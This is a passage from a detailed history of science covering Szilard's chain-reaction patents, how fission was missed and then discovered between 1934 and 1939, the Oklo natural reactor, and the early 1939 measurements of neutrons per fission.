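Szilard's March 1934 application contained a paragraph missing from the published patent. In it he described "pure neutron chains", carried by ordinary neutrons alone. They would be possible only in what he called a metastable element, one whose parts weigh less than the whole, so that breaking it up releases energy. He gave uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles, a sign of instability, and added that other elements might be metastable without any such sign.

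Szilard had named the right element, uranium, almost five years early, but his reason was only partly right. Fission can release energy only if the parts weigh less than the whole. Uranium meets that condition, but so do many heavy elements that slow neutrons will not split. Alpha emission is also a poor guide, because thorium emits alpha particles and slow neutrons do not split it. According to Wellerstein, Szilard had in mind something like artificial radioactivity, with a neutron or two coming off, rather than a nucleus breaking in half.

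It isn't clear who took the paragraph out. Julius Tabin, who introduced the patents in Szilard's collected papers, wrote that Szilard moved a modified version of the material on chain reactions into a later application. A commenter on Wellerstein's post, who signs as Gene and has evidently studied the patents for years, pointed out that ordinary neutron chains still appear in the complete specification of April 1935. Gene thought the examiner had probably struck them out, which Wellerstein found implausible. Gene once asked the British government for the official file, but officials could not find it.

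### Beryllium and the mass of helium

In 1934 Szilard favoured beryllium because, according to the published masses, a beryllium-9 nucleus weighed more than two helium nuclei and a neutron combined. It should therefore have been able to break up by itself, and nobody knew why it didn't. Szilard supposed that something was preventing the breakup and that a neutron might trigger it. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that beryllium's last neutron is so weakly bound that Szilard thought it was not bound at all.

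The published mass of helium was wrong. The reaction produces two helium nuclei, so an error of about one part in 4,700 in the helium mass is enough to make it appear to release energy when it actually absorbs 1.6 million electronvolts.

Szilard wanted to buy enough beryllium to see whether it would sustain a chain reaction, but it was very expensive, so he began with a smaller test. If beryllium was so easy to split, gamma rays from radium should split it. In the summer of 1934 he persuaded St Bartholomew's Hospital in London to let him use its radium, which was not much in use during the holidays, and worked there with T. A. Chalmers of its physics department. They put beryllium next to the radium and a compound of iodine around it. The iodine became strongly radioactive, which it did not do without the beryllium, so the beryllium was releasing neutrons.

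This must have looked encouraging, but radium's gamma rays are energetic, and the experiment did not show how much of that energy beryllium needed. Szilard and six colleagues then varied the voltage of an X-ray tube to find the point at which neutrons appeared. Szilard, in *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, put the threshold at about 1.5 million electronvolts and well below 2 million. A nucleus that needs that much energy to break apart is stable. The result helped persuade the theorist Hans Bethe to revise the mass of helium, and beryllium was no longer a candidate.

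### Whether anyone should have listened

Szilard remembered getting very little support. He told the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett about the chain reaction but could not interest either of them. Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though a Russian physicist might get the money from his government. Szilard then proposed to hire someone to test all 92 elements one by one, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000. Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, who thought the experiment ought to be done. The money never came, and when they met again in late 1945, after Hiroshima, Weizmann told Szilard that he had tried to raise it and failed.

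Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard. He told Grace (2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that the patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that no experiment supported its speculation about what that process might be. The particles in its main example were hypothetical, the doubling reaction consumed energy, and the one passage that named uranium did so for a poor reason. Wellerstein argues that historians who call Szilard a visionary pick out the parts he got right because they know how the story ended.

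In replies on Restricted Data, Gene made a good case that the patent's physics was sounder than its odd vocabulary suggests. Rutherford had proposed in 1920 that neutrons might come in multiples, so double neutrons were a reasonable guess. The vagueness about particles was ordinary patent drafting, since an inventor who claims too little leaves room for a competitor. The beryllium reaction released energy according to the masses accepted in 1934, and the people who measured those masses made the error, not Szilard. Gene also quoted Szilard's sentence about an explosion above the critical thickness and said it described a bomb.

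Gene is right about the masses, since Szilard wrote in the draft that beryllium must be metastable *if* the accepted figure was correct. Wellerstein calculates the energy with today's values and calls the negative answer a hint that Szilard should have taken, which is unfair to someone writing in 1934. Wellerstein has the stronger argument about the bomb. A bomb needs a very fast reaction as well as a k above 1, and Szilard could not estimate how fast an unknown reaction would go.

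They also disagree about why other physicists were unenthusiastic. Gene observes that Szilard's colleagues had not read his applications, so flaws in the details cannot explain their attitude. In Gene's account, they did not believe that the laws of nature allowed atomic power, and he cites a remark attributed to the scientist Henry Tizard: "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?" The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), writes that leading British physicists thought the proposed reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard's obscurity can't have helped. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy profile, describes him as a relative unknown among nuclear physicists.

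Much of this argument is about whether Szilard's mechanism deserved belief. In 1934 it did not, but the search could still have been worth £2,000. A survey of all the elements did not depend on double neutrons, on beryllium, or on any theory of why an element might multiply neutrons, and it would eventually have reached uranium. Wellerstein himself says the plan "wasn't a terrible idea", though he doubts Szilard's skill as an experimenter. Polanyi's answer, to do the experiment, looks right even without hindsight, given how much was at stake and how little the test would cost.

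Other physicists besides Szilard thought of a chain reaction before fission was discovered. Landau described the same requirement in 1934, if Peierls remembered the conversation correctly, that a reaction started by one neutron must release more than one. Joliot-Curie spoke of nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture the next year. Neither is known to have searched for an element that could sustain one. The requirement was apparently not very hard to think of once Chadwick had found the neutron, but only experiments could show whether any element met it.

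### The Admiralty and the plan for secrecy

Szilard worried about what a chain reaction could do long before he had any prospect of producing one. Because he had read Wells, he did not want his patent on the idea to become public. The law allowed a patent to be kept secret only if the inventor assigned it to the government, so he assigned his to the Admiralty without payment. Weart quotes him warning officials of "explosive bodies" many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

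Wellerstein thinks Szilard had a second motive for keeping the patent secret. People who understood weapons would have to see a secret military patent, and Szilard hoped some of them would pay for an investigation. They didn't, and Wellerstein thinks their agreement to keep the patent secret may show little more than patience. He also doubts that Szilard was as worried about a German bomb in 1934 as he was in 1939.

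In 1935 Szilard told one professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, who headed physics at Oxford, that physicists share results from the dangerous area only with others working on nuclei in England, America and perhaps one or two more countries. He expected the answer he got, writing that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

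Weart gives several reasons besides the physics for the cool reception. British scientists disliked patents and suspected that Szilard wanted money. They also found secrecy alien, and even those who felt most responsible for the uses of their work thought secrecy would damage science. Their objection had some force, because in 1935 Szilard was asking physicists to give up the open criticism they relied on to guard against a reaction that nobody could show existed. He revived much the same plan in 1939, by which time physicists had something to keep secret.

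### Indium, and the letter of December 1938

Szilard's work at St Bartholomew's had made him a nuclear physicist, "not in the eyes of Cambridge, but in the eyes of Oxford", as he put it, and Oxford gave him a fellowship in 1935. He kept looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and by now he had a different kind of clue, which came from indium, a metal with two natural isotopes. If each isotope simply absorbed a neutron, indium should show two kinds of radioactivity, each fading at its own rate, but he and Chalmers had found three.

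One possible explanation was that an incoming neutron sometimes knocked out another and left a lighter isotope, which would also be radioactive. One neutron would go in and two would come out. The puzzle stayed open for about four years. In 1938, after moving to America, Szilard spent two weeks at the cyclotron in Rochester, New York, and solved it, publishing the work with Maurice Goldhaber and a third physicist, Hill. The neutrons had not multiplied, and the extra radioactivity came from ordinary indium-115 that the bombardment had left in an excited state and that slowly released its surplus energy.

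On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. He had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, but giving up was reasonable, since both of his best candidates had failed under careful measurement. Still, he had examined only a few of the 92 elements, and those failures did not weaken his old argument about uranium. Weart says that he "had not quite reached uranium". Gene blames too much respect for colleagues. Enrico Fermi in Rome and Otto Hahn's group in Berlin had studied uranium under neutrons for years and reported nothing of the kind, so Szilard assumed that they knew what was happening in it. His equipment was suitable for testing uranium, because the neutrons that radium drives out of beryllium are slow, and any fast ones from a piece of uranium placed beside the radium and beryllium would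 have stood out.

Sixteen days after Szilard's letter, a German journal published Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's paper on what neutrons do to uranium. Szilard learned of the result in January from his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton, and realised at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus ought to release neutrons. On 26 January 1939 he telegraphed the Admiralty, asking it to disregard his letter and keep the patent in force.

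## 1934 to February 1939: How fission was missed, found and first judged

Szilard did not investigate uranium because he trusted the people already studying it. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium nuclei since the spring of 1934, when Szilard filed his first patents. They detected the fragments' radioactivity but attributed it to new elements heavier than uranium, and nearly everyone in the field agreed for more than four years.

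### Rome, 1934

Fermi got his neutrons from a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon, which gave off about a million of them a second. His group aimed them at one element after another, and 47 of the first 68 became radioactive. Where the group could check, the products emitted electrons. A nucleus with too many neutrons emits an electron when one of its neutrons turns into a proton, a change called beta decay. The extra proton moves the atom one place up the list of elements. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the last known element, so if it behaved like the others, it would turn into a new one, element 93.

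Uranium did become radioactive, but in a confusing way. Each radioactive substance loses half its activity in a fixed time, its half-life. One or two half-lives would have been expected, but Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported at least five: about 10 seconds, 40 seconds, 13 minutes, and two or more between 40 minutes and a day.

He concentrated on the 13-minute substance. There was far too little of it to weigh, so the group identified it by which elements it followed through chemical reactions. They dissolved the uranium in nitric acid, added a manganese salt and precipitated the manganese as a solid, which carried much of the 13-minute activity with it. When they mixed in known radioactive isotopes of thorium and protactinium, these stayed in the liquid, so the unknown substance was neither. Similar tests ruled out uranium itself,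 actinium, radium, bismuth and lead.

Fermi's group stopped checking at lead, ten places below uranium. None of the neutron reactions they had seen moved an atom down by more than two places, so going further must have seemed pointless. That left the elements above uranium. Chemists expected element 93 to resemble manganese and rhenium, and the substance with the 13-minute half-life did. The physicist Michael Pearson, in *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015), identifies it as technetium, element 43, a fragment of split uranium. Technetium sits between manganese and rhenium in the same column of the periodic table, so the manganese test could not distinguish it from element 93, which Fermi was hoping to find.

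Fermi called any definite hypothesis about the decays premature, and Casalbuoni and De Curtis quote him as still saying "If these results are confirmed" in January 1935. The Italian press, however, announced the new element at once. By December 1938 the doubts had faded so much that Fermi received the Nobel Prize partly for demonstrating "new radioactive elements produced by neutron irradiation", according to the citation quoted in *Slow neutrons in Palermo* (2025).

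### Noddack's objection

In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi had not excluded the possibility that uranium was breaking into two or more large pieces, which would be isotopes of well-known elements far from uranium in the periodic table.

Fermi knew of Noddack's suggestion and did nothing about it. Emilio Segrè, who had worked in the Rome group, attributed this to her reputation in a 1967 interview that Pearson cites. She and her husband had helped discover rhenium, but they had also wrongly announced the discovery of element 43, and some colleagues thought them too quick to make claims. The Austrian physicist Otto Frisch gave other reasons in *The Discovery of Fission*, a pair of memoirs he and Wheeler published in 1967. He said that she published in a journal physicists hardly read, that she did not explain how a nucleus could break up in this way, and that those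 who did notice her point thought it pedantic.

The journal's lack of readers can't explain Fermi's own silence, though. The missing mechanism was also a poor reason not to check Noddack's claim, because her point was about what the chemistry had excluded, and she was right about that.

### Why the mistake lasted

Physicists had a theoretical reason to think that large pieces could not come out of a nucleus. In 1928 George Gamow had explained how alpha particles escape from heavy nuclei. A charged piece has to get through a barrier, and under quantum mechanics it has a small chance of doing so. That chance falls exponentially as the product of the charges of the piece and the remaining nucleus grows. The product is 2 × 90, or 180, when uranium emits an alpha particle, and 46 × 46, or 2,116, when it splits into equal halves. Using Gamow's theory, Pearson puts the chance of such a split at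 10⁻⁴⁵³ times the chance of ejecting an alpha particle.

Gamow's theory was sound, but physicists applied it to a mistaken picture of how a nucleus might split, in which one ready-made piece leaves and the rest stays unchanged. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus, but he still pictured the energy collecting on one small piece, which then escaped through the barrier Gamow had described.

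Nobody seems to have worked out how much energy splitting a uranium nucleus would release, either. Millikan had noticed by 1930 that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up, and by the time Fermi began bombarding uranium, the published masses were good enough to show that the amount would be huge. Anyone who did the calculation would have known to look for very energetic fragments.

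Meanwhile the results grew stranger. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann took up the problem in Berlin, and by 1937 they had found at least nine half-lives. To explain them, they had to assume that uranium produced three parallel series of the same elements, differing only in an internal state that persisted through successive decays. The series also contained four or five beta decays in a row, whereas natural elements in that region never had more than two. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours that behaved much like lanthanum, element 57. It was a mixture that did contain lanthanum, but after partly separating it they concluded that it was something else.

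Several people came even closer. Fermi looked for alpha particles from bombarded uranium with an ionisation chamber, which detects the electric charge a particle frees in a gas. He wrapped the uranium in thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it always emits, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Gottfried von Droste in Berlin made the same mistake. According to Pearson, other groups apparently saw the fragments' large pulses and blamed their electronics. Strassmann reported barium in 1936, and Meitner reportedly told him to throw the result away.

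Frisch thought that predicting fission from theory in those years would have taken "a stroke of genius". He was probably right, but the discovery did not depend on a prediction. An amplifier set to ignore small pulses could have replaced the foil without stopping the fragments, and Pearson notes that the experiment was no harder in 1935 than in 1939. Anyone who had taken Noddack seriously enough to try to refute her would very likely have found fission.

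### Barium

By late 1938 Hahn and Strassmann believed that three of the substances from uranium were isotopes of radium, element 88. This was hard to explain, because uranium would have to lose two alpha particles to become radium, and slow neutrons seemed to have far too little energy to cause that. So they checked the chemistry again, as they describe in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939).

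Radium is chemically very similar to barium, element 56. To collect a trace of radium, a chemist adds ordinary barium to the solution and makes it come out as a solid, which carries the radium with it. Hahn and Strassmann used barium chloride, which carried down almost nothing else. When they tested the method on unirradiated uranium giving about 400,000 counts a minute, the solid gave 14. Whatever came down from the irradiated uranium was therefore either radium or barium, and at first they dismissed barium as "altogether too unlikely".

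They then tried to separate their radium from the added barium. When barium bromide crystallises slowly, the early crystals take up more than their share of any radium present, so repeating the process concentrates it. But the radioactivity stayed evenly spread through the barium.

To check whether the method failed with so few atoms, they mixed their longest-lived "radium" with a known isotope of radium and crystallised the two together. The known radium concentrated in the usual way, but their "radium" stayed with the barium. They ran a similar test on a decay product thought to be actinium, and it behaved like lanthanum.

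Hahn and Strassmann noticed that barium of mass 138 and element 43 of mass 101 add up to 239, the mass of uranium-238 plus a neutron. They wrote that as chemists they ought to call the product barium instead of radium, but that as "nuclear chemists" close to physics they could not yet take a step that "goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics". They acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them. The journal received the paper on 22 December 1938, the day after Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to give up his patent.

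### A drop that divides

Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, had escaped from Germany that summer and was living in Sweden. Hahn wrote to her about the barium. Her nephew Frisch, who worked at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, spent Christmas with her in a small town near Gothenburg. He did not believe the finding in Hahn's letter, and they went out in the snow to discuss it.

*Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) explains fission by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. The attraction between neighbouring particles acts like surface tension and keeps the drop round. The protons' electrical repulsion opposes this and grows as protons are added. Frisch estimated that the two would cancel at around 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so its shape is only just stable, and the energy a neutron brings in may be enough to make the drop stretch, form a waist and divide. Because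 the whole nucleus deforms, no large fragment has to tunnel out through a barrier, so the old argument against such fragments does not apply.

They estimated the energy released in two ways. The first starts from the repulsion between the fragments. If one is barium, with 56 protons, the other must be krypton, with 36. In million electronvolts, the energy of repulsion is 1.44 times the product of the charges, divided by the distance between the centres in units of 10⁻¹³ centimetres. For centres 14.5 units apart,

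1.44 × 56 × 36 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 200 million electronvolts.

The figure for the distance is doubtful. By modern measurements, two round nuclei of this size would touch at about 12 units, which gives nearly 250, but the fragments are stretched when they separate.

The second estimate uses mass. Meitner remembered the measured masses well enough to do it on the walk. In modern figures, the particles in a nucleus of medium weight are bound more tightly than those in uranium by about 0.9 million electronvolts each. Uranium-235 and the captured neutron make 236 particles, so

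0.9 × 236 ≈ 210 million electronvolts.

This corresponds to losing a little more than a fifth of the mass of a proton. The first estimate depends on the size and charge of nuclei and the second on their masses, so the two could easily have disagreed. If the lost mass had supplied much less energy than the repulsion requires, the fragments could have separated only by tunnelling, which pieces that heavy practically never do.

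Back in Copenhagen, Frisch told Bohr, who struck his head and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" The physicist George Placzek was harder to convince. Uranium already decayed by emitting alpha particles, and the idea that it could also split sounded to him like finding a fatal tumour in a man killed by a car. He urged Frisch to test it. On 13 January 1939 Frisch placed a neutron source near a uranium-lined ionisation chamber and saw the pulses, more than ten times larger than any known particle would give. He described the experiment as very easy. On 16 January he sent both papers to *Nature*, using the word "fission", borrowed from a biologist's term for cell division.

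### Who saw the chain reaction

Bohr's ship reached New York that day. He meant to say nothing until Frisch and Meitner had published, but his travelling companion Léon Rosenfeld did not know this and told a physics club at Princeton about the discovery that evening. Rabi carried the news to Columbia University, where Fermi was working after leaving Italy. Bohr and Fermi spoke about it publicly at a conference in Washington on 26 January.

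Many physicists later described what they thought that month. Philip Morrison, a student at Berkeley, remembered his reaction as one word, "Bombs". His classmate Robert Wilson remembered thinking of a machine to produce energy. But these physicists knew about Hiroshima when they recalled this, so Badash and colleagues sensibly trust documents from 1939 more.

The best of these is the laboratory notebook of John Dunning at Columbia. On the night of 25 January, Dunning and two colleagues saw the large pulses, unaware that Frisch had done so twelve days earlier, and Dunning wrote, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that "secondary neutrons", meaning any released by fission, were "highly important" because they might make "a self perpetuating neutron reaction" possible. On 27 January, about two days after seeing the first pulses, he recorded that the group had agreed to keep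 quiet because of the international implications. He also wrote that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35. That claim rests on memory too, though he had little reason to invent it in a private notebook.

Letters from the next two weeks show that others reached the same idea as quickly. Szilard wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss on 25 January about atomic bombs, but doubted that nuclear power would pay. On 5 February Robert Oppenheimer, the leading theorist at Berkeley, speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium combined with heavy hydrogen "might very well blow itself to hell". Ernest Lawrence told colleagues that his laboratory was looking for neutrons from fission "for obvious reasons".

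Oppenheimer at first rejected fission. His Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper and told Oppenheimer, who "proved" it impossible with an argument about barriers, presumably much like the one from Gamow's theory. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the pulses himself. Within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out as well, and soon he was talking about power and bombs. Alvarez told this story in 1967, 28 years later, but the letter of 5 February makes it easy to believe.

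Frisch was slower, although he had helped explain fission. He had been trying to explain barium, while Szilard had spent years looking for a reaction that released neutrons. Frisch recalled that the release of neutrons had not occurred to him, and that Meitner had thought of it but not of a chain reaction. A Copenhagen colleague, Christian Møller, had to suggest that. The published paper supports his memory on this point. A uranium-235 nucleus that has captured a neutron contains 144 neutrons, while the most common isotopes of barium and krypton contain 82 and 48, which leaves 14 over. Meitner and Frisch saw that the fragments would have too many neutrons and wrote that beta decay would correct this by turning neutrons into protons. Szilard started from the same surplus and concluded that some neutrons must be released. Both things happen, but only measurement could show how many neutrons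 escaped, and several groups set out to measure this that spring.

The public heard little of this at first. On 11 February, in what was apparently the first printed mention of fission and explosives together, the *Science News Letter* told readers to discount talk of the world being "blown to bits". It argued that producing enough neutrons would take more energy than fission released. Rutherford had reasoned the same way earlier, but the argument left out the possibility that fission itself might supply the neutrons.

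### "Nuts!" and "ten per cent"

Fermi's forecast, the most quoted of these weeks, comes from Szilard's recollections in *America 1938 through November 1940*, a typescript among his papers. After hearing about fission in Princeton, Szilard spent a week or more in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi had independently thought of neutron emission and a chain reaction and had discussed them in Washington. Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi to keep such ideas secret, because fission very likely released neutrons, which could lead to a chain reaction and then to bombs.

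A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" He and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, ten per cent." Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying from pneumonia.

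The conversation took place between 26 January 1939, when the Washington conference opened, and 2 February, when Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie about secrecy. Badash and colleagues put it at about 1 February. The wording is less certain than the date, because Szilard recalled it some twenty years later and had been on the other side of the argument.

By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance at ten percent that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could make a chain reaction possible. It is unclear whether his estimate covered only the release of neutrons or the chain reaction as well. Either way, he was not estimating whether anyone would build a bomb or whether a particular assembly would work. Fermi said "Nuts!" in response to a request for secrecy, which went against everything he was used to in science. He did not think the physics was absurd, since he had raised it in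 Washington himself and soon set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard wrote that both of them wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Whether ten percent was a good estimate depends on what was known that week.

Retellings often leave out the date of this exchange. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web essay, goes straight from the street crossing of September 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" and calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor". In 1933 Fermi was in Rome, and Szilard had no element to propose. By February 1939, when the exchange took place, Hitler had been chancellor for six years, several laboratories had seen uranium split, and an experiment could settle the open question within weeks. Moving the exchange to 1933 makes Fermi seem to have dismissed the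 whole idea of a chain reaction on instinct. The essay also asks what physical argument he had for "remote". Szilard's account doesn't give one, so that criticism still applies to the 1939 exchange.

### Whether nature would have done it already

Some people have defended Fermi by saying he had grounds for doubt because the earth had never exploded in a chain reaction. *If Anyone Builds It* discusses this defence in a footnote. Nothing in Szilard's account suggests that Fermi made this argument, but two other physicists did.

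Rutherford relied on this argument in 1922, when he told his friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept soundly. Frisch used a narrower version in 1939, when Møller suggested a chain reaction. He reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons to sustain one.

Rutherford's argument is quite a good reason not to fear that an experiment might set fire to the whole earth, since natural radioactivity has been bombarding ordinary rock for billions of years. It is much weaker as a forecast of what people can build, as Frisch's version shows. The survival of uranium ore is evidence that k is below 1 in ore, with its impurities and whatever water is present. But k depends on the purity and arrangement of the materials, and refined uranium does not occur naturally in stacks of pure graphite blocks. The footnote contains the same point, that engineers can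 arrange atoms on purpose.

A second flaw is that a chain reaction had already happened in uranium ore without destroying the ore, though nobody could have known this in 1939.

In 1972 French analysts checking uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon found slightly too little uranium-235, about 0.717 percent instead of the usual 0.720. Some samples from the mine had far less. The ore also contained the distinctive mixture of isotopes that fission leaves behind. Roughly two billion years ago, several parts of the deposit had become natural reactors that ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. Groundwater acted as the moderator, slowing neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. When the heat drove the water out, the reaction faded until the rock cooled and water seeped back.

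This was possible because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, with a half-life of about 704 million years against 4.47 billion. In two billion years, uranium-235 falls to about a seventh of its original amount, while uranium-238 loses only about a quarter. Uranium-235 makes up 0.72 percent of natural uranium today, so its share two billion years ago was about 3.7 percent, close to the level to which fuel makers now enrich uranium for power stations cooled with ordinary water. The chemist Paul Kuroda had done this kind of calculation in 1956 and concluded that ancient ore could have become critical.

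Still earlier, uranium-235 made up a larger share of natural uranium, but the air held too little oxygen for water to dissolve uranium and concentrate it in rich deposits. Such deposits exist today, but only 0.7 percent of their uranium is uranium-235. At that share, ordinary water and uranium-238 absorb too many neutrons, and k stays below 1 however large the deposit is.

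## Spring 1939: Measuring how many neutrons each fission releases

By February 1939 physicists knew that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons to be stable, but not how many of the extra neutrons escape. The average number released per fission, ν (the Greek letter nu), could have been anything from zero to more than a dozen.

If ν had turned out to be below 1, physicists would have ruled out uranium, as they had beryllium and indium, because purer materials, a better moderator and a bigger pile can raise k but do not change ν. Measuring ν also took fairly modest resources. A laboratory needed a gram or so of radium, some uranium oxide and a few weeks to replace Fermi's estimate of "ten per cent" with a measurement.

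### Telling new neutrons from old

The neutrons from fission are hard to count because an experimenter has to bombard uranium with neutrons to split it, so the apparatus is full of neutrons before the first fission. In January, Frédéric Joliot-Curie thought of simply catching the ones that fission released. Delime (2022), whose thesis follows the Paris team, recounts that Joliot's Austrian colleague Hans von Halban told him rather condescendingly that this was hopeless, because neutrons from the source would mask them. Uranium also absorbs some neutrons while fission releases others, so placing a lump of it in a tank of neutrons can reduce the total even if ν is well above 1.

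Lew Kowarski, a Russian-born chemist who had come late to nuclear physics, found a way round this within hours. He proposed starting the fissions with neutrons of modest energy and using a detector that responds only to energetic ones. Szilard and Chalmers had found in 1934 that gamma rays from radium drive neutrons out of beryllium. Those neutrons all have energies below a million electronvolts, so any much faster ones must have come from the uranium.

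Kowarski surrounded a source of this kind with uranium salts and placed both in a solution containing sulphur, which only fast neutrons can turn into radioactive phosphorus. The run began on 19 February and should have lasted about two weeks, but Halban had it stopped after about ten days because another radium source was too close and might also have been producing phosphorus. The chemist Maurice Dodé then separated out the phosphorus, which had the expected half-life. The experiment showed that fission releases neutrons and that at least some of them are fast, but it could not show how many neutrons each fission releases.

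At Columbia, Szilard had the same idea and a quicker detector. For a neutron source, he had borrowed money to rent a gram of radium and sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, describe placing a box of 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide next to the source, with paraffin wax to slow the neutrons. Their detector was a chamber of helium, in which a fast neutron could hit a helium nucleus hard enough to produce an electrical pulse. They counted about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when they put a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, around the uranium. As a control, they repeated the tests with lead in place of the uranium. The difference of about 45 pulses a minute had to come from fast neutrons that slow neutrons had released from the uranium.

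To turn this into a number per fission, Szilard and Zinn needed to know how many fissions were taking place. They replaced the helium chamber with one lined with uranium oxide and counted 45 fissions a minute. (That this is the same figure as before is a coincidence.) Fragments escape only from a thin skin of the lining, which they estimated to weigh 0.13 grams, so the whole box should have had

45 × 2,300 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 800,000 fissions a minute.

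Two neutrons per fission would make 1.6 million neutrons a minute, of which the chamber registered 45, or about one in 36,000. Szilard and Zinn had to calculate this fraction from the chamber's position and size, the gas pressure and the cross section of helium, which varies a good deal for neutrons of around a million electronvolts. They named the cross section as the main source of error. Their answer was "about two", but they considered only the order of magnitude, one neutron per fission, to be established. The modern value for uranium-235 is 2.42, so their result was about 17 percent too low, a smaller error than they could have expected from their method.

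### Counting every neutron in the tank

The other approach is to measure whether uranium increases the total number of neutrons, regardless of their individual energies. Kowarski later said that physicists were used to thinking of radiation that starts at a source and passes through screens, whereas slow neutrons behave like "a gas which diffuses in a three-dimensional medium". Thinking of neutrons as a gas makes it natural to measure their total number.

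Halban put a radium and beryllium neutron source at the centre of a tank of solution and hung strips of the metal dysprosium at various distances from it. Slow neutrons make dysprosium radioactive, so the activity of each strip gives the neutron density at that point. He measured the density once in uranyl nitrate, which contains uranium, and once in ammonium nitrate, which does not. By the end of February he had plotted density against distance for both solutions. Far from the source, the density fell more slowly in the uranium solution. If uranium only absorbed neutrons, the density should have fallen faster there. Some neutrons must therefore have come from the solution, or started near the source with enough energy to travel further than the rest.

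On 8 March Kowarski took the paper to Le Bourget airport to get it to London by air, because the team assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment. Weart found only one other group working on it, at Columbia. *Nature* published the French paper on 18 March. It reported that fission releases neutrons but not how many, because the team could not yet interpret the whole curve.

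To get a number they had to add up the neutrons in the entire tank. A thin shell at distance r from the source has a volume proportional to r², so

total number of slow neutrons = ∫ 4πr² × (density at r) dr.

Francis Perrin, a theorist with doctorates in mathematics and physics, began helping with the calculations in March. The second paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, gave ν as 3.5 ± 0.7. This was too high by about one and a half times the stated uncertainty. The error was not outrageous, but it was larger than that of Szilard and Zinn, whose estimate was too low.

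Fermi, his student Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein had also measured neutron densities in a tank of water. Their neutrons came from radon mixed with beryllium, as in Rome. Some neutrons from such a source have more than ten million electronvolts of energy, enough to knock a neutron out of a uranium nucleus without splitting it. This was a weakness because a neutron knocked out this way looks much like a fission neutron in the final count. Szilard and Zinn, whose source did not have this problem, reported that the two Columbia results agreed. Both groups sent their papers on 16 March to the *Physical Review*, which published them on 15 April, after Szilard had tried and failed to keep the results secret.

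All the tank experiments that spring had another weakness. The experimenters measured the neutron density along a single line from the source and assumed it was the same in every direction. Because of the r² in the formula, a reading at 20 centimetres counts four times as much as one at 10 centimetres, so a slightly lopsided distribution could produce or hide the effect. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, pointed out that the French excess of neutrons was only about 5 percent, small enough for such an error to matter.

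### The neutrons that came late

The first fission neutrons reported were delayed ones. In February, Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington found that uranium went on emitting neutrons after the bombardment stopped, with a period of about 12 seconds. Fermi had suggested how this could happen. A fragment first undergoes beta decay, which may take seconds and accounts for the entire delay. The decay sometimes leaves a nucleus with enough energy to emit a neutron at once.

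On 24 February the news agency Science Service announced this under a headline about an explosive chain reaction, though its writer, Robert Potter, added that Roberts's neutrons might not be enough to sustain one. They are far too few, because delayed neutrons make up only about 0.65 percent of the total from uranium-235. A thousand fissions release about 2,400 prompt neutrons and 16 delayed ones, so a chain that relied on the delayed neutrons alone would have a k of less than 0.02. In March Science Service wrongly described the French discovery of prompt neutrons as confirming what Roberts had seen.

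Szilard and Zinn used their own apparatus to look for delayed neutrons, which are emitted some time after fission. They irradiated the uranium, removed the radium from the beryllium to shut off the neutron source, and watched the screen for 15 seconds, repeating this 50 times. In more than twelve minutes they saw two pulses, compared with about 560 that they would have seen in the same time with the source in place. Their detector was not well suited to finding delayed neutrons, which have less energy than prompt ones. They could show only that the main emission takes less than a second, though theory led them to expect a far shorter time. This settled that prompt neutrons would have to carry a chain reaction. Delayed neutrons later proved important for controlling one, which probably few people in 1939 foresaw.

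### Neutrons per fission and neutrons per absorption

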